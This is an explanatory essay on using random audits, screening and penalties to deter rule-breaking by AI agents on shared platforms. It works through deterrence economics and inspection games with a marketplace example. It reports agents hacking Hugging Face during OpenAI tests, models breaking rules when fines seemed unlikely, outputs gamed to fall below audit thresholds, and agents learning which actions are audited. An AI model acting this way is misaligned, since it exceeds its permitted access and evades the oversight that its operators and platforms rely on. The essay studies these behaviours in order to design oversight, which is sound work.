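# Random audits and sanctions for populations of AI agents

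## What random audits of AI agents are

A random audit is a close inspection of a case chosen by chance. Tax offices, customs services and food inspectors use random audits because they cannot inspect everything. They give every case some chance of being inspected and penalize the violations they find. If the chance and the penalty are large enough, anyone who breaks the rules can expect to lose more than they gain, even though most violations would go undetected. Researchers have recently begun to apply this reasoning to AI agents, which are now too numerous for human staff to monitor.

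An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as buying, posting or running code, with little step-by-step human direction. Most current agents run on large language models. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's government, describes how an agent works as a loop. The model plans a step, and the software around it carries out the step and returns the result to the model as input for the next one. Auditors of agents mostly read the trace this loop leaves, which is the recorded sequence of inputs, intermediate reasoning, actions and results.

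Each agent has an operator, the person or firm that deploys it and gives it its goal, and a provider, the company that trained the model it runs on. The agent often acts on a platform, which is a marketplace, network or service where the agents of many operators meet. For example, if a shop rents a model from OpenAI and sends an agent to buy stock on an online marketplace, the shop is the operator, OpenAI is the provider and the marketplace is the platform.

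Operators, model providers, platforms, regulators and independent evaluators could all audit agents, but each can inspect different things. An operator has full traces, but only for its own agents. A provider that hosts its model can inspect what passes through it for thousands of operators, but not what happens when operators download the model and run it themselves. A platform has a record of what every agent does there, whoever owns the agent, but it usually cannot see the agent's reasoning. Regulators and independent evaluators can inspect whatever the law or a contract gives them access to.

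Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how far any one organisation's control reaches. Under what they call singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. It can audit them, but it has little need for fines, since it can rewrite or switch off any agent it dislikes. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment with agreed rules. Open environments have no central authority, so there may be nobody with the power to inspect or punish. Audits backed by penalties therefore best suit shared platforms, where the parties have accepted common rules but cannot vouch for each other's agents. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) likewise argues that a counterparty cannot rely on an agent's training or monitoring, because whoever runs the agent controls both.

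Screening checks everything automatically, using few resources, for instance with a filter or a small model that scores each log. An audit is a resource-intensive inspection of one chosen action, record or agent, thorough enough to settle whether it broke a rule. A sanction is the consequence imposed if it did. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) mentions restricted access to communication networks, bank accounts that deactivate when they run out of money and forced payment for computing resources. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that many agents maintain together, uses escalating sanctions that range from warnings through slower access and suspended privileges to bans.

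### Why nobody inspects everything

An investigation from 2026 shows how much work a thorough look can take. In July of that year, agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three outside investigators, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, then spent six days in total at OpenAI's premises. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording a single agent's run. Many were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a fragment of one). This was too much for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of their own. The team used roughly $400,000 in free API credits, which pay for running AI models, and OpenAI had to raise its processing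 limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

That comes to about $300 per transcript. The figure is rough because the credits also covered experiments and the analysis of a separate store of messages. The transcripts came only from agents with some connection to the incident, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched in the same set of tests. Reading 10,000 transcripts from those tests at the same depth would cost about $3 million, and all of them would come from a few days of one company's activity.

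A routine check of a purchase needs far less depth than this, but the costs of many small checks still add up. In a hypothetical marketplace, 10,000 agents each make 20 transactions a day. An agent can break the marketplace's rules in any transaction, for example by misdescribing what it sells, and each violation is worth $10 to whoever decides to commit it.

| Quantity | Value in the example |
|---|---|
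| Agents | 10,000 |
| Transactions per agent per day | 20 |
| Gain from one violation (g) | $10 |
| Cost of one audit | $2 |
| Probability that an audit of a violation recognises it (d) | 0.8 |
| Penalty if caught, including any gain taken back (F) | $250 |

The agents make 200,000 transactions a day, so auditing all of them would cost $400,000 a day, or about $146 million a year. If fewer than one transaction in five were a violation, the audits would cost more than the violators gained. Auditing a random 1% would cost $4,000 a day. The table omits the audit rate, p, because the marketplace chooses it.

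### What chance adds to cheap screening

AI has made it practical to screen everything agents do, and many people in the industry regard this as a bare minimum. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told *Fortune* that constant monitoring of logs "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring" (*The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, 2026). Auditors can also use screening to choose what to audit in full. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tested a lightweight gate that triggers a full audit only when a trace looks suspicious. In two simulated systems, with ten attack runs and ten harmless runs each, the gate cut token use by 82% and 86%, and detection stayed the same.

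Random audits give every action a minimum chance of being audited, including actions that look innocent. If only actions flagged by the gate were audited, a violation that raised no flag would never be checked, so its expected penalty would be zero whether the penalty was set at $250 or much higher. The simulated test does not show how much this matters in practice, because its harmless runs contained no legitimate but sensitive operations, and it left attackers who know about the monitor and avoid obvious cues for later work.

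Some early evidence suggests that fixed audit triggers encourage models to adapt to them. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models under different audit rules. When every score above a threshold triggered an audit, more of the models' outputs than expected came to score just below it. They call this small excess a first sign. The cost of random audits stayed steady as the models changed.

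Unlike a review of flagged transactions, a random audit also provides an estimate of how many violations the screen missed, because its sample includes transactions that the screen passed. This suits current AI auditors, which Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, judge more useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is than for catching every instance.

Random audits are wasteful when violations are rare. If 1% of transactions are violations, 99 in 100 random audits will, on average, examine a transaction that broke no rule, while a good screen will direct the same money to transactions much more likely to be violations. Screening is also wasteful, since somebody has to deal with the cases it flags. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* models a firm that, once caught, can redesign its violation so that the regulator must detect it again. In that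 model, below a certain level of investment, more monitoring may add to the regulator's workload without solving the problem. Sensible schemes will probably use both methods, with screening to find likely offenders and random audits to cover everyone else.

### Four ideas from game theory

The expected value of an action is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. If the marketplace audits 1% of transactions, a violation brings a guaranteed gain of $10 and a 0.01 × 0.8 chance of losing $250. The expected loss is $2, so the expected value of the violation is $8.

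A best response is the action with the highest expected value, given what everyone else is doing. At a 1% audit rate, the best response is to violate, and it remains so until p × d × F reaches the gain from violating. In an equilibrium, every party is playing a best response to the others, so none can do better by changing only its own action.

A randomised strategy is a plan to choose among actions with set probabilities. The marketplace follows one when it gives each transaction a 1% chance of an audit. If it audited every hundredth transaction instead, it would carry out about as many audits, but an agent that worked out the pattern could break the rules in the other ninety-nine without risking an audit.

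It is not yet known whether AI agents behave like the parties in such models. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites experiments in which language models acted much like textbook maximisers of expected value, but declines to build on them. Other work disputes that language models have stable preferences, and findings about one generation of models may not hold for the next.

### Four routes from an audit to a change in behaviour

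An audit can affect what agents do because the agents reason about being caught, because training on penalties changes the model, because operators change what they deploy, or because the platform removes the agents it catches. These routes fail for different reasons, and evidence about one is of little use for judging the others.

Reasoning is the route closest to the classical theory. The agent learns that audits happen, weighs the risk and decides against the violation. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out, however, that AI agents do not by default value money or freedom, so it is unclear how a fine or a prison sentence would affect them. *How to Count AIs* (2026) replies that they need not value either, because an agent that pursues any goal will take account of whatever helps or hinders that goal, provided it learns of the consequence and the consequence falls on the right agent.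 Penalising one copy of a model will not deter another copy that has its own task and no stake in what happens to the first.

Experiments suggest that AI agents can weigh a possible fine against the gain from breaking a rule, and that telling them about the fine can reduce compliance. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve language models as purchasing assistants that were required to use environmentally certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. When the instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time. When the instructions also said that audits were random and unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% for Gemma 4 31B, while five models stayed at 100%. Breaking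 the rule was cheaper on average, because the $2,400 saving was certain and the fine of the same amount was unlikely.

Agents are worse at working out expected payoffs themselves than at acting on payoffs they are shown. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models chose among truthful and distorted reports under different audit rules. When each option's expected payoff was shown, they almost always switched to the option with the highest one. They chose the truthful report much less often when they were given only a description of the audit rule.

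Some agents may not respond to sanctions at all. Hyland-Wood and colleagues simulated a town of agents, all running on a Grok model, in which agents could report each other's crimes and have the offender sanctioned. In one of their studies, a single agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions, and the median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. That agent had been instructed to create conflict, so this was a severe and narrow test. The researchers also roughly calculated that the most common crime gained an agent 80 points against an expected loss of about 69, so even an agent that weighed the two perfectly might have kept offending.

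Random audits during training can work even if the agent has no concept of an audit. During training, a developer scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model towards those that scored well. If the developer audits a random share of the outputs and subtracts a fine from the score for each violation, the adjustments push the model away from violating. Wang and colleagues did this and found that frequent mild fines improved the models more than rare severe ones with the same expected penalty. Only someone who trains the model can use this method, in practice the provider or an operator with its own version. *Deviant Machines* (2026) warns that penalties in training may teach evasion unless the developer keeps the signals it penalises separate from those it monitors.

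Sanctions can also work through the people who operate the agents. An operator whose agents keep incurring $250 penalties can rewrite their instructions, add a check before each purchase or switch to another model. Switching models could matter a lot. In the purchasing experiment, Okamoto and colleagues found overall compliance of between 43.5% and 89.5%, depending on the model, so moving from the worst to the best would have cut violations to less than a fifth of their original level. *Deliberative Curation* treats a sanction partly as a signal to the operator that it must step in. Firms care about money, so the old theory of deterrence applies most easily here. But somebody has to be able to find the operator, and *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* expects agents whose owners have died or have hidden behind shell companies to become common.

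Removal works even if neither the agent nor the operator responds. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), a study of competing agents on a shared platform, uses it as the only sanction. On the example marketplace, with a 1% audit rate, each violation has a 0.8% chance of ending in removal, so an agent commits 125 violations on average before it is expelled. An agent that cheats in all of its 20 daily transactions lasts about six days, while one that cheats once a day lasts about four months. Removal also creates a selection pressure, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists among the things that can produce undesirable behaviour in groups of agents. Here the survivors would include both agents that comply and agents whose violations the audits fail to recognise. An expelled agent may also return by copying itself and registering under new credentials.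 Unless the platform makes new identities difficult or expensive to obtain, expulsion keeps the agent out only for as long as registration takes.

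## How audit frequency and penalty size trade off

A marketplace can reduce cheating by auditing more transactions or imposing larger penalties. Economists have long asked how far one can replace the other, and most of their answers build on Becker (1968), *Crime and Punishment*. Becker treated crime as an ordinary economic choice, in which a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what they could get by spending their time and resources on something else. (Utility is a number that measures how much someone values an outcome.) Offenders need no unusual motives, because their costs and benefits may differ from other people's.

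### From Becker's model to an audit rate

Suppose that an offence brings income Y, that the courts convict the offender with probability p, and that the punishment is as bad as losing an amount of money f. The expected utility of the offence is

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Risk-neutral people care only about how much money they end up with on average. For them, U(Y) = Y, and the formula reduces to Y − p × f.

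Becker's p covers everything that has to happen before a punishment follows. For audits it helps to separate the audit rate, p, from the detection probability, d. With a gain of g and a penalty of F, a violation is worth g − p × d × F on average. Compliance is worth zero. A risk-neutral party therefore has nothing to gain by violating when

p × d × F ≥ g, or equivalently p ≥ g ÷ (d × F)

If the expected penalty exactly equals the gain from a violation, a seller is indifferent between violating and complying, so a real marketplace would set the expected penalty a little higher. A seller who makes $10 from a violation and then loses $250 ends up $240 worse off than an honest seller.

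In the example marketplace, g is $10, d is 0.8 and F is $250, so the audit rate must be at least 10 ÷ (0.8 × 250), or 5%. The table gives the rate for other penalties and detection probabilities, assuming 200,000 transactions a day and audits that cost $2 each.

| Penalty (F) | Detection probability (d) | Audit rate needed | Audits a day | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 0.8 | 100% | 200,000 | $400,000 |
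| $250 | 0.8 | 5% | 10,000 | $20,000 |
| $250 | 0.4 | 10% | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| $5,000 | 0.8 | 0.25% | 500 | $1,000 |
| $5,000 | 0.4 | 0.5% | 1,000 | $2,000 |

With a penalty below $12.50, even auditing everything would not deter a $10 violation, because audits miss a fifth of violations. Whatever the penalty, halving the detection probability doubles the number of audits needed, and more accurate audits reduce it. At the $250 penalty, even a perfect audit (d = 1) would still leave the marketplace needing 8,000 audits a day instead of 10,000. Switching would save money only if each perfect audit cost less than $2.50.

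### Tax evasion as a choice under risk

Becker's offender chooses only whether to commit the offence, while a taxpayer can also choose how much to hide. Allingham and Sandmo modelled this choice in *Income Tax Evasion* (1972), and economists still use their model as a starting point for studying audits.

A taxpayer has income W, faces a tax rate t and declares an amount X. The tax office audits with probability p, and an audit always reveals the true income, so d is 1. On any income that an audit uncovers, the taxpayer pays a penalty rate s, which is higher than t and replaces the ordinary tax. The taxpayer chooses X to maximise

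(1 − p) × U(W − tX) + p × U(W − tX − s(W − X))

A taxpayer who declares all their income could hide one dollar, which would save t in tax but lose them s with probability p. These amounts are tiny compared with their income, so their attitude to risk hardly matters, and they will keep declaring everything if p × s is at least t. This is the deterrence condition again, applied to each dollar of income.

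Attitudes to risk matter once the condition fails. For a taxpayer with an income of $100,000, a tax rate of 30% and a penalty rate of 60%, full declaration requires an audit rate of 50%. At any lower rate, a risk-neutral taxpayer would hide all of the income and evade the full $30,000 of tax. A risk-averse taxpayer, who would give up some money on average to avoid uncertainty, hides less. A common model of risk aversion is logarithmic utility, in which the same percentage loss is equally painful to rich and poor. A taxpayer with this utility evades $14,000 of tax at an audit rate of 40%, $7,000 at 45% and nothing at 50%.

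Raising the penalty deters this taxpayer slightly more than raising the audit rate by the same proportion. Raising the audit rate by an eighth, from 40% to 45%, cuts the evaded tax from $14,000 to $7,000. Raising the penalty rate by an eighth instead, from 60% to 67.5%, cuts it to $5,600. Becker had shown that risk-averse offenders respond more to a percentage increase in the punishment than to the same percentage increase in the probability of punishment. Offenders who enjoy risk respond more to the probability, and risk-neutral offenders respond equally to both. He pointed out that the common belief among judges that certainty deters more than severity implies that offenders like risk.

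The effect of the tax rate depends on how the tax office calculates the penalty. Allingham and Sandmo based it on the hidden income, whereas many tax offices base it on the evaded tax. Yitzhaki (1974) showed that this difference changes the model's predictions. If the tax rate in the example rises from 30% to 40% and the penalty stays at 60% of hidden income, the penalty falls from twice the evaded tax to one and a half times. With the audit rate still at 40%, the taxpayer now hides all their income. If the penalty is always twice the evaded tax, it rises along with the tax, and evasion falls from $14,000 to $12,000, because the higher tax leaves the taxpayer poorer and more cautious. Yitzhaki's correction to the arithmetic is still valid, although most evidence on taxpayers contradicts the prediction that higher taxes reduce evasion.

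That correction is also useful outside taxation. In the marketplace, a flat $250 penalty and a 5% audit rate deter violations worth up to $10, but a violation worth $40 would need a 20% audit rate. If the penalty is instead 25 times the gain, a 5% rate deters violations of every size, because the gain cancels out of the condition. But the marketplace then has to estimate what each violation was worth.

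### Becker's case for rare audits and large penalties

Becker looked for the combination of conviction probability and punishment that costs society least. He added up the net damage from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of punishing them. Prison costs both the offender and the rest of society, but a fine costs society almost nothing because somebody else receives the money the offender loses.

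Suppose offenders are risk neutral, and the state halves the probability of conviction and doubles the fine. The expected punishment stays the same, so people commit the same number of offences and do the same damage, but enforcement costs less. The state can repeat this step indefinitely, so the cheapest policy is an enormous fine with a probability of conviction close to zero. Risk aversion strengthens the argument, because risk-averse people offend less when the same expected punishment comes as a small chance of a large loss.

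In the marketplace, the daily cost of enough audits is $5 million divided by the penalty in dollars. Raising the penalty from $250 to $5,000 saves $19,000 a day, and raising it again to $50,000 saves only another $900. Most of the savings therefore come well before penalties become extreme, and a fairly small drawback to the higher penalty would justify stopping at $5,000.

Becker suggested that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very severe. English courts in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries seldom carried out the death penalties that the law allowed for lesser crimes. Marketplace auditors might likewise hesitate to confirm a violation if doing so would ruin the seller, which would lower the detection probability, d. But at a penalty of $5,000, d would have to fall from 0.8 to 0.04 before the marketplace needed as many audits as it does at $250.

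### Offenders who dislike risk

Becker's argument leaves out the burden of living with a small chance of a ruinous fine. Polinsky and Shavell (1979), in *The Optimal Tradeoff Between the Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, counted this burden as a loss to society. Some people ought to commit certain acts even though a penalty applies, such as breaking a contract that would cost more to keep than it is worth. These people bear the risk of the fine, so if they are risk averse, a smaller and more frequent fine may be better overall.

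This cost depends on how large the penalty is relative to the violator's wealth. Consider an operator with $6,000 and logarithmic utility. Each violation carries an expected loss of $10 under either scheme above. The operator would pay about $10.21 to avoid a 4% chance of losing $250, only 21 cents more than the expected loss, but about $21.46 to avoid a 0.2% chance of losing $5,000.

The larger penalty can still be worth it because it saves the marketplace $19,000 a day in audits, while adding about $11 in risk to each violation that still happens. If each violation comes from a different operator like this one, the saving exceeds the extra risk as long as there are fewer than about 1,700 violations a day, or just under 1% of transactions. Risk aversion also lowers the cost of deterrence, since about 233 audits a day, rather than 500, would be enough to stop this operator from violating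 for a $10 gain.

Kaplow (1989), in *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, extended the objection to acts that nobody ought to commit, such as tax evasion. Deterring everyone may cost too much, and those who remain undeterred bear risk. In his numerical examples, each person has wealth of 12 and each act does harm of 1. Nine-tenths of people would gain 0.1 from the act, and the rest would gain 1. When enforcement was cheap, the best policy was to impose the largest fine violators could pay, with a probability of about 3.9%. This deterred everyone, so nobody paid the fine and it imposed no risk.

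When Kaplow made enforcement more expensive, deterring the tenth of people with high gains from violating was no longer worthwhile. The best policy was then a 0.6% chance of a fine of 9.84, although violators could have paid about 11.9. Accounting for risk lowered the fine by about a sixth, but it still took most of a violator's wealth. Kaplow concluded that concern about risk probably does not justify very low fines, since raising them slightly would add only trivial risk.

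### Penalties for those who complied

Auditors also make mistakes. If they wrongly mark one compliant transaction in 100 as a violation, and every seller complies, the 5% audit rate leads to 100 wrongful penalties a day of $250 each. The 0.25% rate leads to five a day of $5,000 each. Both add up to $25,000 a day, so moving to rare audits and large penalties does not increase the total taken from honest sellers.

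The large penalty concentrates losses on fewer honest sellers. A seller whose agent makes 20 transactions a day loses an average of about $913 a year to wrongful penalties under either scheme. With the small penalty, the seller pays three or four separate charges in a typical year. With the large one, most sellers lose nothing in a given year, but about one in six loses at least $5,000. Some honest sellers might leave the marketplace rather than accept that risk.

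In *The Cost of Antitrust Deterrence*, Block and Sidak argued that society should not rely on huge, rarely imposed penalties for price fixing, because prosecutors and judges sometimes mistake efficient or competitive behaviour for collusion.

Errors also weaken deterrence itself. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, pointed out that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because obeying the law no longer protects them fully from punishment. If e is the chance that an audit wrongly marks a compliant action as a violation, honest sellers face an expected loss of p × e × F, and the deterrence condition becomes

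p × (d − e) × F ≥ g

With a $250 penalty, an error rate of 1% raises the audit rate needed to deter cheating only from 5% to about 5.1%, while an error rate of 20% raises it to 6.7%. If auditors flagged honest and dishonest transactions equally often, no penalty would deter anyone.

Defenders of large penalties can reply that rare audits leave money for careful review. The marketplace saves $19,000 a day by moving from a $250 penalty to a $5,000 one, and in this example it has only five wrongful cases a day to correct, so it could spend up to $3,800 of the saving on a second inspection of each. Large penalties are therefore easier to defend where a second inspection can settle the facts than where the rule itself is vague, since a second auditor may repeat the first one's mistake when applying a vague rule.

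### Small and grave violations

Stigler's main objection was that severe penalties for minor offences can encourage serious ones. If the law cuts off a thief's hand for taking $5, he wrote, the thief might as well take $5,000. Such a law lacks what Stigler called marginal deterrence, the extra punishment that discourages someone from choosing a worse offence over a lesser one.

Suppose that sellers in the marketplace can gain $10 by misdescribing a product or $100 by taking payment for a product that does not exist. If every violation carries a $5,000 penalty and the audit rate is 0.2%, the expected penalty is $10 in both cases. Sellers who misdescribe a product break even on average, while those who sell a nonexistent one make an average profit of $90. To deter nonexistent sales at the same audit rate, the marketplace would have to raise the penalty for them above $50,000. At a 5% audit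 rate, a $2,500 penalty would be enough. Rare audits therefore require a much wider range of penalties.

This becomes a problem if sellers cannot pay the highest penalties. If $5,000 is the most that anyone can lose, deterring the fraud requires an audit rate of 2.5%, which costs $10,000 a day instead of $1,000. At that rate, a flat $5,000 penalty would deter both violations if sellers gained only what the marketplace expects. Marginal deterrence still matters because some sellers may gain more and violate anyway, and a flat penalty gives them no reason to choose the lesser violation. A $500 penalty is enough to deter misdescription at the 2.5% rate, which the marketplace needs for the fraud in any case, so it might as well reserve the $5,000 penalty for the fraud.

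Penalties that can apply only once cause a similar problem. At a 5% audit rate, each violation has a 4% chance of leading to a penalty. A seller who cheats in all 20 of the day's transactions gains $200 and has about a 56% chance of being caught at least once. If the marketplace collects $250 for each violation it detects, the seller breaks even on average. If it collects at most $250 per day, however many violations it detects, the expected penalty is only about $140, so cheating all day is profitable on average, although cheating once only breaks even.

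Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, describe a case of this kind in the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The agents expected that cheating could get them disqualified, but they would lose at most the credit for the task. No OpenAI model had ever solved any of the tasks that made up most of their discussions with each other, and stopping earned no credit either. An unauthorised attempt was therefore never worse for an agent than giving up. Agents that believed they were already disqualified had nothing more to lose by continuing. Giving some credit for stopping would have helped by lowering the net gain from a violation and giving the agents something to lose.

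### Which assumptions hold for AI agents

The arithmetic of audits is the same for people and AI agents, but whether behaviour changes as the formula predicts depends first on whether anyone weighs the gain g against the expected penalty p × d × F. A firm that operates agents probably does, at least roughly. The evidence is less clear for the agents themselves. In the purchasing experiment by Okamoto and colleagues, the fine only equalled the gain, so meeting the deterrence condition would have required detecting every violation. The experiment therefore shows that weak penalties can fail, but not whether adequate ones would have worked.

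Whoever weighs the gain from cheating against the expected penalty needs a reasonably accurate idea of the audit rate. If the marketplace audits 5% of transactions but a seller believes it audits 1%, the seller expects to lose $2 per violation and will cheat to gain $10. The marketplace can announce its rate, but sellers may not believe it, and rare audits are hard to confirm from experience. With a 0.25% audit rate, an agent that cheats 20 times a day for 30 days still has about a 22% chance of never being caught. With a 5% rate, it has almost none. Schemes that save money through rare audits therefore depend more on people and agents believing the announced rate.

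An agent that knew not just the audit rate but which transactions the marketplace would audit would cheat only when it was safe, and a larger penalty would not stop it. Gans and Holden show that when an agent can learn the selection at some cost to itself, the minimum audit rate does not fall as penalties rise. Suppose an agent can pay $9 to learn whether a transaction will be audited. This is worthwhile if the chance of no audit, multiplied by the $10 gain from cheating, exceeds $9. The marketplace must therefore audit at least 10% of transactions, even if the penalty is $1 million. Rare audits with large penalties are the most vulnerable to such spying, so the marketplace should select transactions as late as possible and keep the selection secret.

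Finally, the violator must be able to lose F. An operator cannot pay more than it owns, and a fine may not matter to an agent at all. Gans and Holden argue that providers have more freedom in setting penalties because they write the agent's training objective. That also weakens the objection about risk, since a penalty in training does not threaten anyone's savings. But Gans and Holden caution that a nominal sanction need not change how an agent ranks its options, and that large penalties work only if evidence of the violation survives attempts to hide it.

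A provider that can set any penalty may still not want to make audits very rare. At a 0.25% audit rate with a detection probability of 0.8, an average of one in 500 violations leads to a penalty, so a short training run might include none. This may partly explain why Wang and colleagues got better results from frequent mild fines than from rare severe ones with the same expected value. A risk-neutral party who already knew the odds would have treated the two alike, but a model in training has to encounter penalties before they can change its behavior.

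## What happens when the auditor also responds to incentives

The deterrence condition gives the audit rate that a marketplace needs, but it doesn't explain why the marketplace would keep to that rate. Each audit costs $2. If penalties work and nearly everyone complies, most audits will find nothing, and somebody will propose cutting the audit team's budget. Game theorists study this problem with inspection games, in which one side chooses whether to violate a rule and the other chooses whether to inspect. *Inspection Games*, a survey by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), traces these games to the analysis of arms control in the 1960s.

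### The inspection game

Suppose catching a violation is worth $100 to the auditor, perhaps because the marketplace pays its audit team a bonus. The other numbers, including the $250 penalty, come from the running example. The table gives the average payoffs for a single transaction.

| | Auditor inspects | Auditor does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Seller complies | Seller $0, auditor −$2 | Seller $0, auditor $0 |
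| Seller violates | Seller −$190, auditor +$78 | Seller +$10, auditor $0 |

No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. If the auditor never inspects, the seller will violate. If the seller always violates, the auditor earns $78 by inspecting, so it will inspect. The seller will then comply to avoid losing $190. Once the seller complies, the auditor saves $2 by not inspecting, so it will stop, and the seller will violate again.

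The only equilibrium is one in which both sides randomise, and each side's probabilities have to leave the other with nothing to gain by switching. The seller is indifferent between violating and complying at the familiar audit rate of 5%. The auditor is indifferent when the average audit pays for itself. If v is the share of transactions that are violations, c is the cost of an audit and R is the value of a catch, this happens when

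v × d × R = c, or equivalently v = c ÷ (d × R)

In the example, v is 2 ÷ (0.8 × 100), or 2.5%. This holds as long as 2.5% of all transactions are violations and the auditor can't tell which ones, even if no seller chooses at random whether to commit a violation.

The day's 200,000 transactions would include 5,000 violations. The auditor would audit 10,000 transactions and catch 200 of the violations. It would spend $20,000 and earn $20,000 from its catches, so it would have no reason to audit more or less.

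### The paradox of penalties

Each side's behaviour depends on the other side's payoffs. The audit rate depends on the seller's gain and penalty, and the violation rate depends on the auditor's costs and rewards. In the next table, one number changes at a time.

| Change | Audit rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 2.5% |
| Penalty rises from $250 to $500 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Gain from a violation rises from $10 to $20 | 10% | 2.5% |
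| Cost of an audit falls from $2 to $1 | 5% | 1.25% |
| Value of a catch rises from $100 to $200 | 5% | 1.25% |
| Audits recognise every violation | 4% | 2% |

When the auditor also responds to incentives, doubling the penalty ends up halving the number of audits and leaving the number of violations unchanged. At first the larger penalty makes cheating unprofitable, so violations fall. The auditor then finds too few violations to make auditing worthwhile, and cuts back until cheating is profitable again. The political scientist George Tsebelis drew attention to this result in 1989, and it became known as the paradox of penalties. He accused analysts who overlooked it of the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", which is treating an opponent as a force of nature that doesn't react to what they do.

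Even within the model, the paradox holds only under certain conditions. If the penalty is below $12.50, sellers violate however often the auditor inspects, so raising it from $10 to $20 would cut violations from 100% to 2.5%. The auditor must also be able to change how often it inspects. If the marketplace has a fixed budget for 8,000 audits a day, a $500 penalty is enough to deter a $10 violation, but a $250 penalty is not.

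The effect of a larger fine also depends on who receives it. If the auditor keeps the fine and values a catch at that amount, a larger fine gives it more reason to inspect. The violation rate would be 1% with a $250 fine and 0.5% with a $500 fine.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) summarises a later debate over whether the paradox holds when the parties meet repeatedly or when there are more than two of them. It also cites a 2004 paper by Luciano Andreozzi in which rewarding police officers increases crime. The table predicts the opposite effect for a more valuable catch, so the simple game is a poor guide to exact numbers.

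Laboratory experiments support about half of the paradox. In studies by Heiko Rauhut and by Daniele Nosenzo and colleagues, which Agarwal and colleagues also summarise, larger penalties led inspectors to inspect less, but offenders responded to penalties more than the equilibrium predicts. In a marketplace run by people, larger penalties should therefore reduce both violations and audits, and the drop in audits should offset some of the deterrent effect.

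### Announcing an audit rate and keeping to it

The paradox disappears if the auditor can commit to an audit rate. Suppose the marketplace announces that it will audit 5.1% of transactions whatever it finds, and sellers believe it. A violation then loses money on average, so sellers comply. The marketplace carries out 10,200 audits a day, barely more than before, and violations fall from 5,000 to zero. If it then doubles the penalty, it can halve the audit rate and sellers will still comply, as Becker's analysis implied.

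Michael Maschler proved a result of this kind in 1966, and *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a simpler proof for any two-by-two game of this type. As the announced inspection rate rises from zero, the other side keeps violating until the rate reaches the equilibrium level, then switches to compliance, which makes the inspector's payoff jump. Any further increase only wastes inspections, so the best rate to announce is the one the inspector would have used without commitment. The other side's expected payoff doesn't change, so the inspector gets the whole benefit of commitment.

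With commitment, the marketplace now spends $20,400 a day and recovers none of it, because audits of honest sellers earn no bonuses. The commitment is worthwhile if the 5,000 violations it prevents would each have done more than about $4 of damage.

The marketplace could save the whole $20,400 by quietly stopping the audits, at least until sellers noticed. Maschler imagined a roulette wheel that decides whether an inspection takes place. A platform could use a random draw that outsiders can verify afterwards, so they could tell if an audit had been skipped. It could also hand the audits to a separate body with its own budget and rewards. Agarwal and colleagues cite economic work showing that such delegation can restore commitment, although it gives the auditor and the audited a chance to collude.

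Commitment isn't always the better choice. In *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games*, Leshem and Tabbach consider enforcement that can repair harm as well as deter it. An enforcer may then prefer to wait and match its effort to the amount of non-compliance it sees. On the marketplace, this might apply if an audit let the buyer recover the money. Flexibility is less useful when an audit comes too late to undo the harm, as when an agent has leaked private data.

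### When the auditor has only a few inspections

An auditor can apply an announced rate of 5% indefinitely, but many inspectors have a fixed number of visits. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, asked how an inspector should spread a limited number of inspections over a longer series of events, such as seismic events under a nuclear test ban. The inspected party can count the inspections, so it knows when none are left.

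In a simple example, a marketplace can audit a seller in one of the next three weeks. The seller plans at most one violation. It gains 1 if the violation succeeds and loses 1 if the marketplace audits it that week, since an audit always detects a violation. Working backwards from the last week gives the solution.

If the audit is still unused in the last week, the marketplace will certainly use it, so the seller complies and gains nothing. With two weeks left, let p be the chance of an audit this week. A seller who violates now has an expected gain of (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p. A seller who waits gains 1 if the audit happens this week, because next week will be safe, and otherwise gains nothing, so the expected gain is p. The two expected gains are equal when p is 1/3, and each is then 1/3.

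With three weeks left, violating is again worth 1 − 2p. Waiting is worth 1 if the marketplace uses its audit now and 1/3 if it doesn't, which comes to p + (1 − p) ÷ 3. The two are equal when p is 1/4, which gives the seller an expected gain of 1/2. Overall, the marketplace has a 1/4 chance of auditing in the first week, 1/4 in the second and 1/2 in the third. The last week is the most likely because after an early audit the seller can violate without risk in the weeks that remain.

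A larger penalty narrows this gap but doesn't close it. With the marketplace's usual numbers, a caught seller ends up $240 worse off, 24 times the $10 gain. By von Stengel's formula, the chance of an audit in the first week is then 1 in 27, and the seller's expected gain falls to about 74 cents.

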